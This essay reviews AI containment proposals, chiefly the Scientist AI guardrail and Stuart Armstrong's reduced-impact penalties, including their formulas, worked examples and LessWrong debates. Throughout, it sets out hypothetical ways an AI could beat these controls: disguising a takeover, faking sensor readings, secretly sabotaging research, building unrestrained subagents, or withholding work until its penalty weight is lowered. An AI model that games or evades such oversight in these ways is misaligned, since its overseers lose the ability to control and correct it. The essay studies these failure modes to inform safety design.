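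The predictor proposed in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) largely resembles an oracle, but its builders would try to control it at a different stage. Armstrong asked how to contain a finished superintelligence that might already want to escape. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose to "train the AI within the box", so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences.

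The Scientist AI proposal starts with the training data. A language model learns to continue human writing, and may pick up human drives along with the facts. Scientist AI's training data would normally record a sentence from a website as a claim that a particular person made at a particular time. If somebody writes "I would do anything to survive", the system has to explain why a person would write that, rather than learn to write it. Only things like direct measurements and proven statements would enter the data as facts.

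Training then moves the system towards the probabilities that follow from this fixed data and a set of starting assumptions. Nothing that happens after people read its answers affects training, so the system is never rewarded for changing the world. A counterfactual oracle also gains nothing from influencing its readers, but it keeps learning from what happens when its answers stay hidden.

Finally, a guardrail checks each answer or action before release. The system estimates the chance of a specified harm if it releases the answer or action and if it does nothing, then compares the two in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Suppose an agent proposes restarting a power plant, and the system estimates a 1% chance of an accident with the restart and 0.1% without it. The restart makes the odds about ten times higher, a difference of 2.3 in natural log-odds. If the operators have set the limit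 at 1, which allows the odds to rise by a factor of about 2.7, the system blocks the restart.

Bengio and his co-authors prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. For a harmful plan to pass the guardrail, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. If it had to underestimate the danger on all of 20 questions, and each error was equally likely to be an overestimate or an underestimate, this would happen by chance about once in a million times.

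The calculation is reassuring only if the errors have no common cause. A predictor that had acquired a wish to escape would make all 20 errors for the same reason. The 2026 paper argues that such predictors are rare to begin with and that training never favours them, because it does not reward consequences. This argument is plausible, and the result depends on it. Bengio and his colleagues have specified what the system that prepares the data must do, but have not yet provided a complete method for doing it, so nobody can yet test whether a real predictor trained this way would stay free of goals.

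Yudkowsky's 2012 objection also still partly applies. Scientist AI has to search through a vast number of possibilities to come up with useful theories. Bengio and his colleagues would train one component to suggest explanations and put any further planning into separate code that people can inspect and the guardrail can check. This makes the planning easier to see than it would be inside a single network, but the system as a whole still plans.

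They also acknowledge that their safety argument does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people who use accurate predictions to do harm. The guardrail can miss a danger if the data contain no sign of it. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described how someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal, doing it and reporting what happened. The systems administrator made the same change to his programs. Bengio and colleagues proposed security measures and laws to prevent this, and thought that only global coordination could end the race between companies and countries. They hoped that governments would find it easier to agree on limits if they could get many of AI's benefits without agents.

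In the meantime, the guardrail may be the most practical use of the idea, because it doesn't require companies to give up agents. *AI Safety* (2026) discusses Scientist AI in this supervisory role and recommends independent verification and operational controls alongside it. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested other systems that predict the results of an agent's actions, and found that the predictions could be unreliable and that even reliable ones might not lead to safer decisions. A company that installs a guardrail also has to accept delays and blocked actions, and it has a commercial reason to raise the limit whenever a rival's agent gets more done.

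## Measuring how much an AI changes the world

Scientist AI's guardrail estimates how much an action would raise the chance of a specified harm, so somebody has to specify the harm first. In 2012 Armstrong suggested a broader comparison that would not need a list of harms, which is hard to finish. If people tell an AI to make paperclips without killing anyone, it can still imprison them, and if they rule that out, it can still make them miserable. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, note that the list has to keep growing as the AI becomes more powerful. They wanted to tell the AI instead to leave the world much as it would have been without the AI. If that worked, even an AI with a crude goal like making paperclips would make a few more of them and do nothing else important.

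Armstrong had first set out the idea on LessWrong in *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), where he asked readers for mathematical tools to make it rigorous. He started from how an AI's goals help predict the future. A person playing Deep Blue cannot foresee its moves, but he knows that he will lose because he knows the program is trying to win. Likewise, if a superintelligence is trying to fill the universe with paperclips, its goal is the most important fact anyone could know about the future, far more important than who becomes the next American president. Armstrong reasoned that, conversely, knowing the goals of an AI with little impact should not help much in predicting the future, and a world without the AI should look much like the world with it.

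Armstrong had already considered a simpler option, an AI that aims for a good enough result instead of the best one, and thought it unlikely to work. He hoped reduced impact would give people time to correct their mistakes, and perhaps let them use an unfriendly AI to help build a friendly one. He did not expect reduced impact itself to make an AI friendly.

### The master, the disciple and event X

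To measure its impact, an AI has to work out what the world would be like without it. Armstrong made this question precise by imagining two AIs, a master and a disciple. The master's only action is to write the disciple's source code, and the disciple then does the work in the world. The master sends the code down a wire, and a random event X determines whether it arrives. The disciple starts if X = 1, but the code is erased if X = 0. The builders make X = 1 very likely, since they want the work done, but the small chance of X = 0 gives the master a definite alternative to consider.

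For each program it might write, the master calculates two sets of probabilities for the future, one assuming X = 1 and the other X = 0. The more they differ, the greater the program's impact. The master subtracts a penalty for this difference from the utility it expects, and writes the program with the highest total.

Armstrong and Levinstein dropped the second AI and let X switch on the first. The signal that starts the AI passes through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it. The builders can make that chance as small as they like, because the probability of rain given a blocked signal does not depend on how often signals get blocked.

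It matters that X is random. Armstrong gave the example of a politician who has promised to let the code through. If he blocks it, he may have a brain tumour, and then the two futures differ for a reason unrelated to the AI. Another problem is that when X = 0 and nothing happens, the builders will probably try again, so the "world without the AI" may contain the AI a day later. Armstrong and Levinstein thought that adjusting the AI's goals could deal with this. They also recommended a box, with the unusual purpose of stopping people from noticing whether the AI was on, so that its mere existence would not change anything.

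### Grouping worlds together

The obvious way to compare the two futures, adding up the differences between each possible world's two probabilities, does not distinguish small impacts from large ones. A world that contains a working disciple has almost no chance of occurring if X = 0, and a world without one has almost no chance if X = 1. The sum is therefore about 2, its maximum, whether the disciple bends one piece of wire or covers the planet in factories. In 2008 Yudkowsky had found the same defect in an infinite penalty for affecting the world, since every action scored equally badly.

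Armstrong's remedy was coarse-graining, which means treating worlds that differ only in unimportant detail as the same world. The idea extends the 2012 oracle paper's proxies for human survival. People would choose a huge number of measurable quantities, such as the GDP of every country, the volume of sewage pumped through each city, the price of circus tickets and the amount of pesticide used on strawberries. Worlds that matched on all of these quantities would form one cell. The master then estimates how much more or less likely the disciple makes each cell.

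Only 300 yes-or-no quantities produce 2³⁰⁰ cells, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of particles in the observable universe. Armstrong and Levinstein thought that a superintelligence would require millions or billions of quantities, and they hoped that no AI could gain much power without disturbing at least one of them. They did not claim that the measurements would restrain an AI that already controlled the world and could set them to any values it liked, so the penalty has to deter the AI before it begins to take control.

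For this reason Armstrong wanted one disturbed quantity to count as much as a thousand. He compared the alternative to a guard who reports that every camera shows no intruder, except for camera 5, which is broken. He applied the same rule to time, using the largest deviation at any moment, so that seizing the world would still count even if the AI later returned the quantities to normal. A reader objected that any use of an AI would make the world very different in a hundred million years, so the largest deviation would always be enormous. The reader suggested giving later moments less weight.

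The quantities are hard to choose well. The AI's own electricity consumption would show at once whether it was on, although a whole county's consumption might hide this. If the measurements are too fine, a single paperclip puts the world in a different cell, and the AI receives the maximum penalty. If they are too coarse, a disaster may leave the world in the cell where it would have been anyway.

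However, the definitions do not have to be exact. Armstrong and Levinstein would accept "the signal on this wire" as a definition of the Shanghai stock exchange's closing figures, because the quantity only has to be something that a takeover would disturb. Readers of the 2012 post were not satisfied. One argued that if builders could make an AI care about the iron in the atmosphere, and not just the reading on an iron sensor, they would already have done much of the work of making it care about people. Armstrong replied that iron is much easier to define than love. It is, but an AI that cares only about sensor readings could still fake them, just as it could fake the 2012 proxies.

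Armstrong also said that he would not know where to begin looking for a loophole in a few million constraints, but that he could certainly find one in any wish for immortality. A reader replied by supposing that a person three standard deviations more intelligent than the people who wrote the constraints would have about a 1% chance of getting round them on each attempt, with each attempt taking a few days. He expected this person to succeed within a year. At three days per attempt, the chance of success in a year is about 70%. A superintelligence could make its attempts by calculation, before it did anything that the constraints might catch.

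The formula also matters. In one version, Armstrong and Levinstein define the penalty as the largest difference for any single cell:

R = max |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | not X)|,

where V_w is the list of values that all the quantities take in world w. Suppose that without the AI there are a billion equally likely cells, and that a takeover would lead to a billion completely different ones, also equally likely. The two futures have nothing in common, but no single cell's probability has changed by more than one in a billion, so the penalty is almost zero. An AI could lower its score by adding random variation to the world it had taken over. Adding up the differences avoids this problem, because the sum here is 2.

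### Comparing shapes and information

Armstrong's 2012 post also considered measures that do not match worlds with each other. One compares the shapes of the two distributions. Without a powerful AI, probability is spread across many different worlds, but with a paperclip maximiser nearly all of it falls on worlds full of paperclips. The master could compare the distributions' averages, spreads and peaks, then reweight the worlds, for instance by how simple they are to describe, and compare the shapes again.

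The weakness is that very different futures can have probability distributions of the same shape. An election with four equally likely winners and a paperclip maximiser with four equally likely ways of stacking its paperclips both give distributions with four equal peaks. Armstrong and Levinstein admitted that an AI might pass the test and still organise the future entirely around its goal.

Statisticians often compare distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution predicts outcomes drawn from another. It is infinite if something that can happen under one distribution is impossible under the other. Here X = 0 is certain in one future and impossible in the other, so the divergence is infinite for every AI, harmless or not. Armstrong and Levinstein mentioned related measures that stay finite but left open whether any would work.

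Armstrong had suggested measuring how much extra information someone would need to describe the future without the disciple, given a description of the future with it. A small amount would indicate a small impact. But the shortest description of the future with the disciple may be the master's source code plus the fact that X = 1, because the master can calculate that future. Changing the 1 to a 0 would then describe the other future, so the extra information would be tiny even if the disciple destroyed the Earth. He proposed allowing only descriptions considerably shorter than the master's code, even though they would leave out some detail.

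His last group of measures concerned how much the master learns from X compared with its other evidence. To an AI that tracked every particle, the name of the next president would be no more important than the name of a plant in Armstrong's back garden, because the plant affects the particles around it and within eight minutes its species affects the positions of atoms in the sun. Facts differ in importance only for a mind that works with averages, such as temperature and pressure. These measures would therefore work better on an AI that cannot follow every detail.

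Armstrong was more hopeful about asking whether X changes which facts are important. Suppose some complicated pattern of lights and sounds can take control of a human mind. That fact matters less than the name of the next president if nobody builds a dangerous AI this year, but it matters much more if an AI is trying to take over. To escape notice, the AI would have to use only facts that were going to be important anyway, and use each of them to just the right extent. Armstrong thought this would be an immense challenge even for a superintelligence. But he had no clear way to calculate the importance of a fact, which the AI would need in order to calculate a penalty.

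### The penalty and its weight

In February 2013 Armstrong returned to comparing probabilities, in a LessWrong post called *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*. He limited the comparison to a region F of the future. If w is a possible world and w_F is what happens in F in that world, the penalty for w is

R(w) = |P(w_F | X = 1) − P(w_F | X = 0)|.

The AI maximises U − R, where U is its ordinary utility and R is the total penalty, summed over all worlds. If F leaves out the factory where the AI works, the same events can happen in F whether or not the AI exists, so the two futures can overlap.

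Suppose F has only three possible histories. An AI's goal is for at least one paperclip to exist. The AI can do nothing, make one paperclip in the ordinary way, or take over the world and disguise most of what it has done.

| What happens in F | Probability with no AI | If the AI makes one paperclip | If the AI takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary year | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.500 |
| A recession | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.100 |
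| A visibly transformed world | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.400 |
| Penalty R | | 0.01 | 0.80 |

Let U be the probability that the paperclip exists. It is 0 if the AI does nothing and 0.99 if it makes one paperclip, since the machine might jam. Taking over the world would let the AI guard against accidents and raise U to 0.9999, so without a penalty it would do so for a gain of 0.0099. The builders can multiply the penalty R by a weight m, so that the AI maximises U − mR.

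| Weight m | Do nothing | Make one paperclip | Take over | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.9899 | 0.9919 | Take over |
| 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.1999 | Make one paperclip |
| 10 | 0 | 0.89 | −7.0001 | Make one paperclip |
| 100 | 0 | −0.01 | −79.0001 | Do nothing |

Making the paperclip scores higher than the takeover when 0.99 − 0.01m is greater than 0.9999 − 0.8m, which requires the weight m to be above about 0.0125. It scores higher than doing nothing when m is below 99. The AI therefore does what its builders want for any weight between these two limits, and the upper limit is almost 8,000 times the lower.

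This depends on U having a maximum that the AI can nearly reach by harmless means. If U were the number of paperclips, without limit, a takeover that produced 10⁴⁰ of them would far outweigh any penalty the builders were likely to set. In his 2012 example, Armstrong gave no credit for paperclips beyond the first thousand. Armstrong and Levinstein add that the penalty, unlike the utility, has no upper limit. But the formulas that use differences in probability do limit it, because the sum of the differences cannot exceed 2 and the largest single difference cannot exceed 1, so the weight alone determines how large the penalty for a disaster can be.

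The safe range also depends on the AI being unable to hide a takeover well. If better disguise reduced the takeover's R from 0.8 to 0.0102, the range would shrink to weights between 49.5 and 99, and at an R of 0.0101 it would disappear.

Manfred, a LessWrong contributor, pointed out a worse problem. A plan with a small chance of catastrophe gets a low R. Suppose a third plan makes the paperclip with U = 0.9999 and has no effect on F except for a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. The plan moves only 0.001 of the probability from ordinary futures to the catastrophe, so R is 0.002. The harmless paperclip has an R of 0.01, because it slightly changes the odds of a recession. No weight on R makes the AI prefer the harmless plan. If the weight is below about 500, the AI chooses the plan that might kill everyone, and if it is higher, the AI does nothing.

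The sum treats all changes of the same probability alike, so a recession counts as much as an equally probable extinction. Builders could give worse changes a higher penalty, but they would then have to tell the AI which changes are worse, which Armstrong had hoped to avoid.

Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures offers a partial answer. It uses a large collection of utility functions, and the penalty is the greatest difference that X makes to the expected value of any of them, even in combination with other facts about the world. If one of these functions assigns human extinction a value of minus one million, a one in 1,000 chance of extinction produces a difference of 1,000. Nobody has to specify which function is right, but the collection has to include something close to what people care about. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested that the AI, or another superintelligence, could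 choose a collection likely to contain actual human values. People would then be relying on a superintelligence's understanding of human values, although they would not need it to identify the correct ones.

### Whether the AI would cancel its own side effects

Yudkowsky commented under the 2012 post that Armstrong was "on fundamentally the wrong track". Chaos magnifies the tiny disturbances he had described in 2008, so the world with the AI would drift away from the world without it. Yudkowsky argued that an AI with a large penalty for such differences would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to force events back towards the course they would have taken without it. He called the penalty an obvious recipe for "something that will exert lots and lots of power".

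Christiano, who had helped Armstrong with the post, was also pessimistic about the approach but thought this objection was wrong. His first reason was that the AI can always do nothing. It can do so without any penalty by sending a blank message, which is what the wire delivers when X = 0. If the builders destroy all traces of the AI's reasoning, nobody can tell a blank that the AI chose from one that chance produced. If the AI's utility lies between 0 and 1, it will therefore never accept a penalty greater than 1. The builders then need a measure that gives massive nanotechnology a penalty of at least 1 and gives some useful action a penalty smaller than its benefit.

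His second reason was that the penalty compares the AI's beliefs about the future. In Armstrong's earlier example, an AI may be sure that switching it on will change where a hurricane strikes. But if it has no idea where the hurricane would strike in either case, it gives each place the same probability in both, and the penalty is zero. The AI has to estimate the two probabilities separately and then subtract. If it directly estimated how different the two worlds would be, it would get a large number, and Yudkowsky's objection would apply.

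Yudkowsky asked for a concrete case and supplied one, in which an oracle answers "yes" when asked whether a computer program will ever stop. Seeing the answer makes the questioner sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle realises this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

Christiano replied that the oracle could not realise this. He imagined that a hurricane depends on a million small events, at least one of them random, and happens if an odd number of them occur. A sneeze always changes the outcome, but it leaves the probability at 50%. The LessWrong contributor wedrifid objected that the oracle might have some information about each of the other events, in which case the sneeze would change the probability. This is correct, but the change is usually tiny. Even if the oracle is 90% sure about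 each of 100 other events, the sneeze shifts the probability of a hurricane by only 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about two parts in ten billion.

Armstrong and Levinstein later took the same position as Christiano. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because he gets apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast had a large effect, but they did not want to count it as a large impact, because many trivial events could have swung the election and the AI could not have foreseen this one's effect.

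Wedrifid then produced a better case, in which the large effect is predictable. Someone again asks an oracle whether a program will stop. It will, and the oracle sees that this proves a theorem. The researchers don't yet know that the theorem leads to a new result in applied physics, and then to a new way of producing energy, but the oracle can foresee that answering "yes" will transform the economy. Wedrifid added that refusing to answer might be even worse, because it would show how significant the answer was. Yudkowsky congratulated him and said his own example would have been an answer that predictably makes a researcher break up with a partner, after which the oracle goes to extreme lengths to reunite the couple.

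Christiano's first argument answers the point about refusing, since the researchers cannot tell a refusal from an erased answer, but it does not fully answer the rest. Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1 to the oracle and the penalty has a weight of 1. A blank scores 0. A plain "yes" scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, because the oracle foresees the new energy industry and the penalty of 1.5 it would bring. If the oracle says "yes" and then secretly sabotages the research, it might reduce the penalty to 0.2 and score 0.8. It would then choose sabotage, even though it could leave the answer blank and incur no penalty.

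The builders can prevent this only if their measurements detect the sabotage itself. Armstrong's rule of taking the largest deviation at any moment was meant for such cases, since the oracle would have to interfere with the researchers before it could restore the world to its expected course. If the measurements are good enough, the penalty for sabotage exceeds the gain and the oracle sends a blank. Armstrong accepted this result. He imagined an AI built by a company that was about to sell shares, so that the AI's success would predictably move the Dow Jones, and said that it would output nothing.

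Christiano was therefore right that chaos alone gives the AI no reason to take over the weather. Yudkowsky's objection still applies to effects that the AI can predict, and these are hard to avoid because people want a useful AI to have effects they can count on. The designers have to find measurements under which the AI loses more by covering up an effect than it gains from the effect. Even then, the AI may refuse to do its most valuable work.

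Christiano also described a limited scheme that avoids much of this difficulty. The AI sits in a well-insulated box and is penalised only for changes outside the box during the next hour. After thirty minutes the operators destroy everything in the box except one stored answer, which they read when the hour is over. The AI has no reason to suppress the consequences of its answer, since they come too late to count. Yudkowsky asked whether the safety came entirely from the time limit, the short answer and the destruction of the computer, rather than from the impact measure. Christiano said that the measure served only to penalise an AI that broke out during the hour to seize its reward. He called it "just a formalization of 'stay in the box'" and doubted that Armstrong could get a more generally useful version.

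His defence also makes safety depend on what the AI believes. If a disciple uses a solvent that the master does not know is poisonous, the master calculates no penalty for the deaths. The formula does not distinguish a chaotic effect from one the AI has failed to understand. Armstrong and Levinstein also worried that an AI able to modify itself might change the part that estimates probabilities, and so change the penalty. In theory, an AI committed to low impact would avoid this so that its later versions kept the commitment. They were not fully reassured, because if sloppy programming defined the probabilities as the output of a certain box, for example, the AI could alter the box.

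### When any action is news

The first AI of this kind would have a large effect on the world merely by working. In 2012 Armstrong set this problem aside for later. A reader of the post explained how serious it could be. The AI would realise that people would learn from its existence, and that what they learned would change the future of AI. It would then have a reason to stop them from learning anything or from using what they had already learned.

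Armstrong replied with what he called a poor solution, meant to show that the problem was not hopeless. The builders would hide the disciple in a box surrounded by chaotic processes. A second random event, Y, would have a very small chance of destroying the box and everything in it after an hour. Utility indifference would make the master indifferent to whether Y happened, so it would calculate that the disciple had little effect on the future as long as it stayed in the box. Another reader asked what anyone would gain from this. Armstrong also suggested committing in advance to a million different experiments, so that no single one would make much difference to society.

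By 2017 he and Levinstein regarded this as the main problem with the simplest way to get work out of a low-impact AI, which is to give the penalty a very large weight and reduce it until the AI does something useful. They also worried that, because nobody knows how fast to reduce the weight, the builders might take a million steps with the AI doing nothing and then skip the whole safe range in the next one. But there may be no safe range at all, because people would report and discuss anything the AI did, and the discussion might affect economic policy, philosophy and the development of AI. In the paperclip example, if news of the first paperclip raised its R to 0.8, the same as the takeover's, the AI would take over at any weight below about 1.25 and do nothing above that.

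Once such AIs were common, one more paperclip would be unremarkable. But the small impacts of a thousand AIs could add up to a large change in the world. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed making each AI indifferent to the others. They were uneasy about relying on such fixes, because people stop patching an idea "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe", which may be long before it is safe.

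They saw more promise in the fact that people can describe the good effect they want far better than all the bad effects they fear. The builders could exempt only that good effect from the penalty. Armstrong had started on this idea in November 2013 with the LessWrong post *Reduced impact AI*. In the post's example, governments want an AI's help to aim a giant laser at a comet, and the AI needs an output channel that the penalty does not cover.

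## Getting useful work from a low-impact AI

If a laser destroys a comet that is about to hit Earth, billions of people live who would otherwise have died. An AI that supplies the coordinates for aiming the laser therefore cannot have a low impact, and a penalty that worked as Armstrong intended would stop it from supplying them. In *Reduced impact AI* he looked for a way to get the coordinates anyway. He imagined a superintelligence with the crude goal of saving all humans, largely free to move around. He wanted it to supply the coordinates, switch itself off and do nothing else.

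### Looking for traces fifty years later

Armstrong started from a case where low impact is obvious. If investigators come back after 50 years and find no evidence that a certain Mr Y ever existed, he probably changed very little. An AI might fool human investigators or kill them all, so Armstrong replaced them with an idealised version of the AI's own reasoning, with almost unlimited memory and time. Nobody has to build this examiner, because the real AI only estimates what the examiner would conclude, just as an art forger who can't run a laboratory's tests can still guess that they would expose a painting.

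The examiner's evidence is the position and velocity of every particle 50 years from now. Any plan the AI has for year 60 must exist in some physical form in year 50, so the AI cannot avoid the test by delaying its plans. Armstrong made the data slightly noisy, because in a deterministic universe perfect data would let the examiner reconstruct the past and detect any AI, however harmless. He also gave the AI a private room. After an hour, the builders overwrite the AI's mind and shake the room vigorously, which makes it possible for the AI to leave no trace.

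The penalty for an action is

E′[P(S | X, B) / P(S | ¬X, B)].

X is the random event that turns the AI on, and ¬X means the signal fails and the AI stays off. B is background knowledge about the world before that moment. S is the data in the slice, which depends on what the AI does. P is the probability that the ideal examiner would calculate, and E′ is the real AI's estimate of the average. A ratio of 1 means the data are just as likely without the AI as with it. A ratio of 1,000 is strong evidence that the AI existed.

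Suppose that the AI's estimates match the examiner's. Let *p* be the probability of a particular S if the AI ran, and *q* its probability if the AI did not. The AI did run, so each S turns up with probability *p*, and the expected ratio is

Σ *p* × (*p*/*q*) = Σ *p*²/*q* = 1 + Σ (*p* − *q*)²/*q*.

The last step works because the *p*s and the *q*s each add up to 1. Statisticians call the final sum the chi-square divergence. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two futures are identical. The penalty is therefore at least 1, and the AI reaches that minimum by acting as if it had never existed.

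A single possible trace, such as an unexplained crater on the Moon, might have a probability of 0.5 if the AI ran and 0.1 if it did not. The expected ratio is then 0.5²/0.1 + 0.5²/0.9, or 2.78. If the probabilities are 0.11 and 0.10, it is only 1.001.

This penalty also does better than Armstrong's summed differences, which scored a plan with a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone above making a harmless paperclip. Making the paperclip raised the chance of a recession from 0.100 to 0.105, which gives a ratio of 1.0003. If extinction would otherwise have a one in a million chance, the dangerous plan gives a ratio of 2. But if extinction already had a 1% chance, the dangerous plan's ratio would be 1.0001, and it would again score better than the paperclip. The ratio measures how surprising a trace is, not how bad, so a harmless scratch that nothing else could have made would be penalised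 as heavily as a disaster.

The AI maximises E′(U) minus λ times the penalty, where U is a utility between 0 and 1 and λ is the penalty's weight. Armstrong admitted that for most values of λ the AI would either pursue U almost without restraint or do nothing, and that he did not know what would happen in between.

### The output channel

To get the coordinates out, Armstrong added the AI's message to both halves of the ratio:

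E′[P(S | X, O, B) / P(S | ¬X, Õ, B)].

O is the message the AI sends along one particular wire. The examiner now takes the message as given and looks for any further sign of the AI. The destruction of the comet follows from the message, so it no longer counts against the AI, but a hidden factory still does.

The ratio's denominator requires a message even though the AI never ran. Armstrong connected the wire to a noisy gas, whose random fluctuations could in principle produce any message. Daniel Dewey, his colleague at FHI, pointed out that if the examiner learned that the starting signal had failed but perfect coordinates had arrived anyway, it would conclude that something else, perhaps a cosmic ray, had turned the AI on. The numerator and denominator would then both describe worlds with a working AI, so even a takeover might leave the ratio close to 1. Õ solves this by specifying that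 the same message arrived and that the gas produced it.

One reader doubted that this was enough. The chance that random noise produces a given 100-byte message is about one in 10²⁴¹, so almost any other explanation looks plausible by comparison, including that aliens controlled the gas. An AI that believed such an explanation might minimise its effect on a world that does not exist. The reader suggested asking for one bit at a time, since noise produces the right bit half the time.

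Armstrong acknowledged that his design mainly removed back channels, and that the message itself could still be very dangerous. Another reader imagined coordinates that only chip the comet, so that a fragment destroys a chosen city. Armstrong replied that an AI with the goal of saving humans would gain nothing by this. Someone else pointed out that people can argue lucidly that destroying one city would make humanity safer, and a superintelligence that only counts survivors might agree. The builders therefore have to limit what the wire can carry, as they would with a low-bandwidth oracle.

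Armstrong conceded that for the moment there was little difference between the penalty and an ordinary box. A reader offered a better defence than his, pointing out that a computer without a network still gives off sound and radio waves, and that a superintelligence might discover routes out that its builders have never heard of. The penalty gives the AI a reason to avoid every route, including those its builders didn't think to block.

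One reader also suggested that the AI could cheat the examiner by running amok for 49 years and spending the last year putting everything back. Armstrong answered that it would have to recreate 49 years of art, engineering and human memories, and also replace the light that had already left the solar system. The reader then suggested that the AI could use the permitted message to help, by aiming the laser so that the comet broke up into a cloud of dust that hid the Earth from the rest of the universe. They discussed making the slice thicker or starting it sooner, which would leave less time to hide anything.

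### Two AIs with half an answer each

In April 2015 Armstrong proposed a design that needs no exempt channel. One AI supplies the laser's *x*-coordinate and another supplies the *y*-coordinate. Armstrong and Levinstein later called them Alice and Bob. Each plans on the assumption that the other's signal will fail. If Bob's coordinate is wrong, the laser will miss no matter what Alice sends, so sending the correct *x*-coordinate has almost no impact on the world she is planning for. She sends it because her goal rewards her for being right, and Bob reasons the same way. Both signals actually arrive, so the laser hits.

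Suppose that each coordinate has a million possible values and that a failed signal produces a random value. On Alice's assumption, sending the right coordinate raises the chance of a hit to one in a million, a negligible impact. But a reader pointed out that people might get the other coordinate elsewhere. If Alice estimates a 10% chance that astronomers will work it out, sending her coordinate raises the chance of saving the world by about 10 percentage points, so she may stay silent.

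The design doesn't require the builders to deceive anyone, because utility indifference can make Alice care only about worlds where Bob's signal fails, even if she is almost certain it won't. Another reader asked why builders who can control an AI's assumptions so precisely would bother to split the task. Armstrong answered that "deflect the asteroid without otherwise changing much" is hard to define. Reduced impact and a false assumption both seemed easier to define, and together they produce the same result.

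A more serious problem is that Alice plans as if the world is about to end. One commenter suggested that she might start a Ponzi scheme to buy more computers, choosing investors who would not want their money back before the asteroid struck. The assumption that makes her coordinate harmless would also lead her to disregard most long-term damage, because she expects nobody to live to suffer it.

Armstrong and Levinstein add that the design works only if the AIs cannot find out about each other. If Alice and Bob are robots that meet in a corridor, each has to act as if the other is inactive while watching it move, and nobody can predict what they will do.

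### Subagents

Armstrong soon found what he considered a critical flaw. Instead of sending the coordinate herself, Alice could build a subagent, such as a robot that sends the right coordinate if Bob's signal fails and does something else otherwise. Her penalty covers only the case where Bob's signal fails, and in that case the robot is harmless. She has no reason to make it safe in the other case, which will almost certainly happen.

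Armstrong's proposed remedy was to restrict Alice's output further, so that a superintelligence studying everything she produced could not tell that Bob's signal mattered to her. If the robot's program does not depend on Bob, directly or indirectly, the robot will behave the same way whether or not his signal arrives. Alice cannot foresee every situation the robot will meet, so she would probably have to make it generally safe. Armstrong thought the idea had potential but still had holes.

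The 2017 paper extends the problem to concepts. Armstrong and Levinstein hoped that an AI could learn what low impact means when the other AI is off, form general rules such as "don't take over the world", and give those rules to a subagent that works when both are on. But an AI could also learn the rule "if the other AI is off, do nothing, and if it is on, start a nuclear war", which fits the first case perfectly.

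People can see that the rule is artificial, but it is hard to say why in terms a machine could use. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the difficulty with an invented colour, "grue". On a common version of his definition, a thing is grue if it is green and first examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every green emerald examined before that date is also grue, so the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, although the second implies that emeralds first examined later will be blue. Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to exclude such concepts.

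### What the 2017 paper added

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* collects these ideas and again subtracts a weighted penalty, μR, from the AI's ordinary utility. The paper keeps the two-AI design and the output channel, and adds the channel to other penalties. For example, the largest difference in the probability of any cell becomes

R = max |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|,

which is the earlier formula with a plain O added to both halves. Armstrong and Levinstein still describe a backup system that produces random messages, but Dewey's reason for using Õ applies to this formula too.

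They also revised the search for traces. An examiner with every particle's position might detect any AI, so they proposed giving the examiner the data gradually, in random samples. R is the smallest proportion of the data at which the expected ratio, or its inverse, exceeds 10. If an AI has rebuilt the planet, a millionth of the data might be enough to reveal it, while a single paperclip might not show up until the examiner had half. This is a sensible measure of impact, but R falls as impact rises, so subtracting μR as a penalty would favour rebuilding the planet. Subtracting μ(1 − R) would correct this.

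Any coherent message reveals a working AI, so the builders could also put a human or a chatbot in the box to answer if the AI stays off. But this would give a low-impact AI a reason to imitate the human or chatbot perfectly, which is safe but useless. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggested taking a later announcement, rather than the message, as given.

Suppose the AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and a random device picks the stock if the AI is off. A year later, if the chosen stock has beaten all the others, the AI's owners announce that the advice was good. The AI has to make the world look like one where the random device picked the best stock, which has a one in 1,000 chance of happening without the AI. Armstrong and Levinstein compared the AI to a pump that raises the probability of something people could have achieved anyway. The method works better for picking stocks than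 for aiming a laser at a comet. If a randomly aimed laser has a one in 10¹² chance of hitting the comet, a world where it hits by luck is already so strange that requiring the AI's world to resemble it may not be much of a safeguard.

The most obvious way to set the weight μ is still to lower it until the AI does something useful, which risks skipping the safe range. A reader of the 2013 post also noticed that an AI that expects its builders to keep lowering μ could refuse to work until μ is too low to restrain its successor. Armstrong thought builders could block this kind of cooperation between versions.

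Armstrong (2017), in *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas*, shared the paper online, and the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied with a dilemma about the laser. If people have a formal model of the laser and the asteroid, they can ask a safe mathematical oracle for the answer and don't need Alice and Bob. If they want the AI to work out the physics, the "correct *x*-coordinate" could be dangerous, because the number might affect the world in unintended ways. The design is therefore most useful where people understand the physics well enough to recognise a safe answer but not to calculate it, which may be a narrow range of cases.

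A LessWrong user later questioned the starting event, X. If X is a photon passing through a half-silvered mirror, learning that the photon got through is slight evidence about the laws of physics, so the two futures differ for a reason unrelated to the AI. Builders could tell the AI to assume today's theory of physics in both cases, but then it would calculate no penalty for a device that is harmless under that theory and catastrophic under the true one.

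The same user asked what happens if the photon is blocked and the builders start an identical AI three months later. Either AI could plant a bomb set to explode in the fourth month. The world would end the same way whether or not the first AI ran, so neither would incur a penalty. The builders could promise never to try again, and they would give up almost nothing by doing so because the signal is so unlikely to fail. But they could not make that promise for a rival laboratory.

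### From comets to vases

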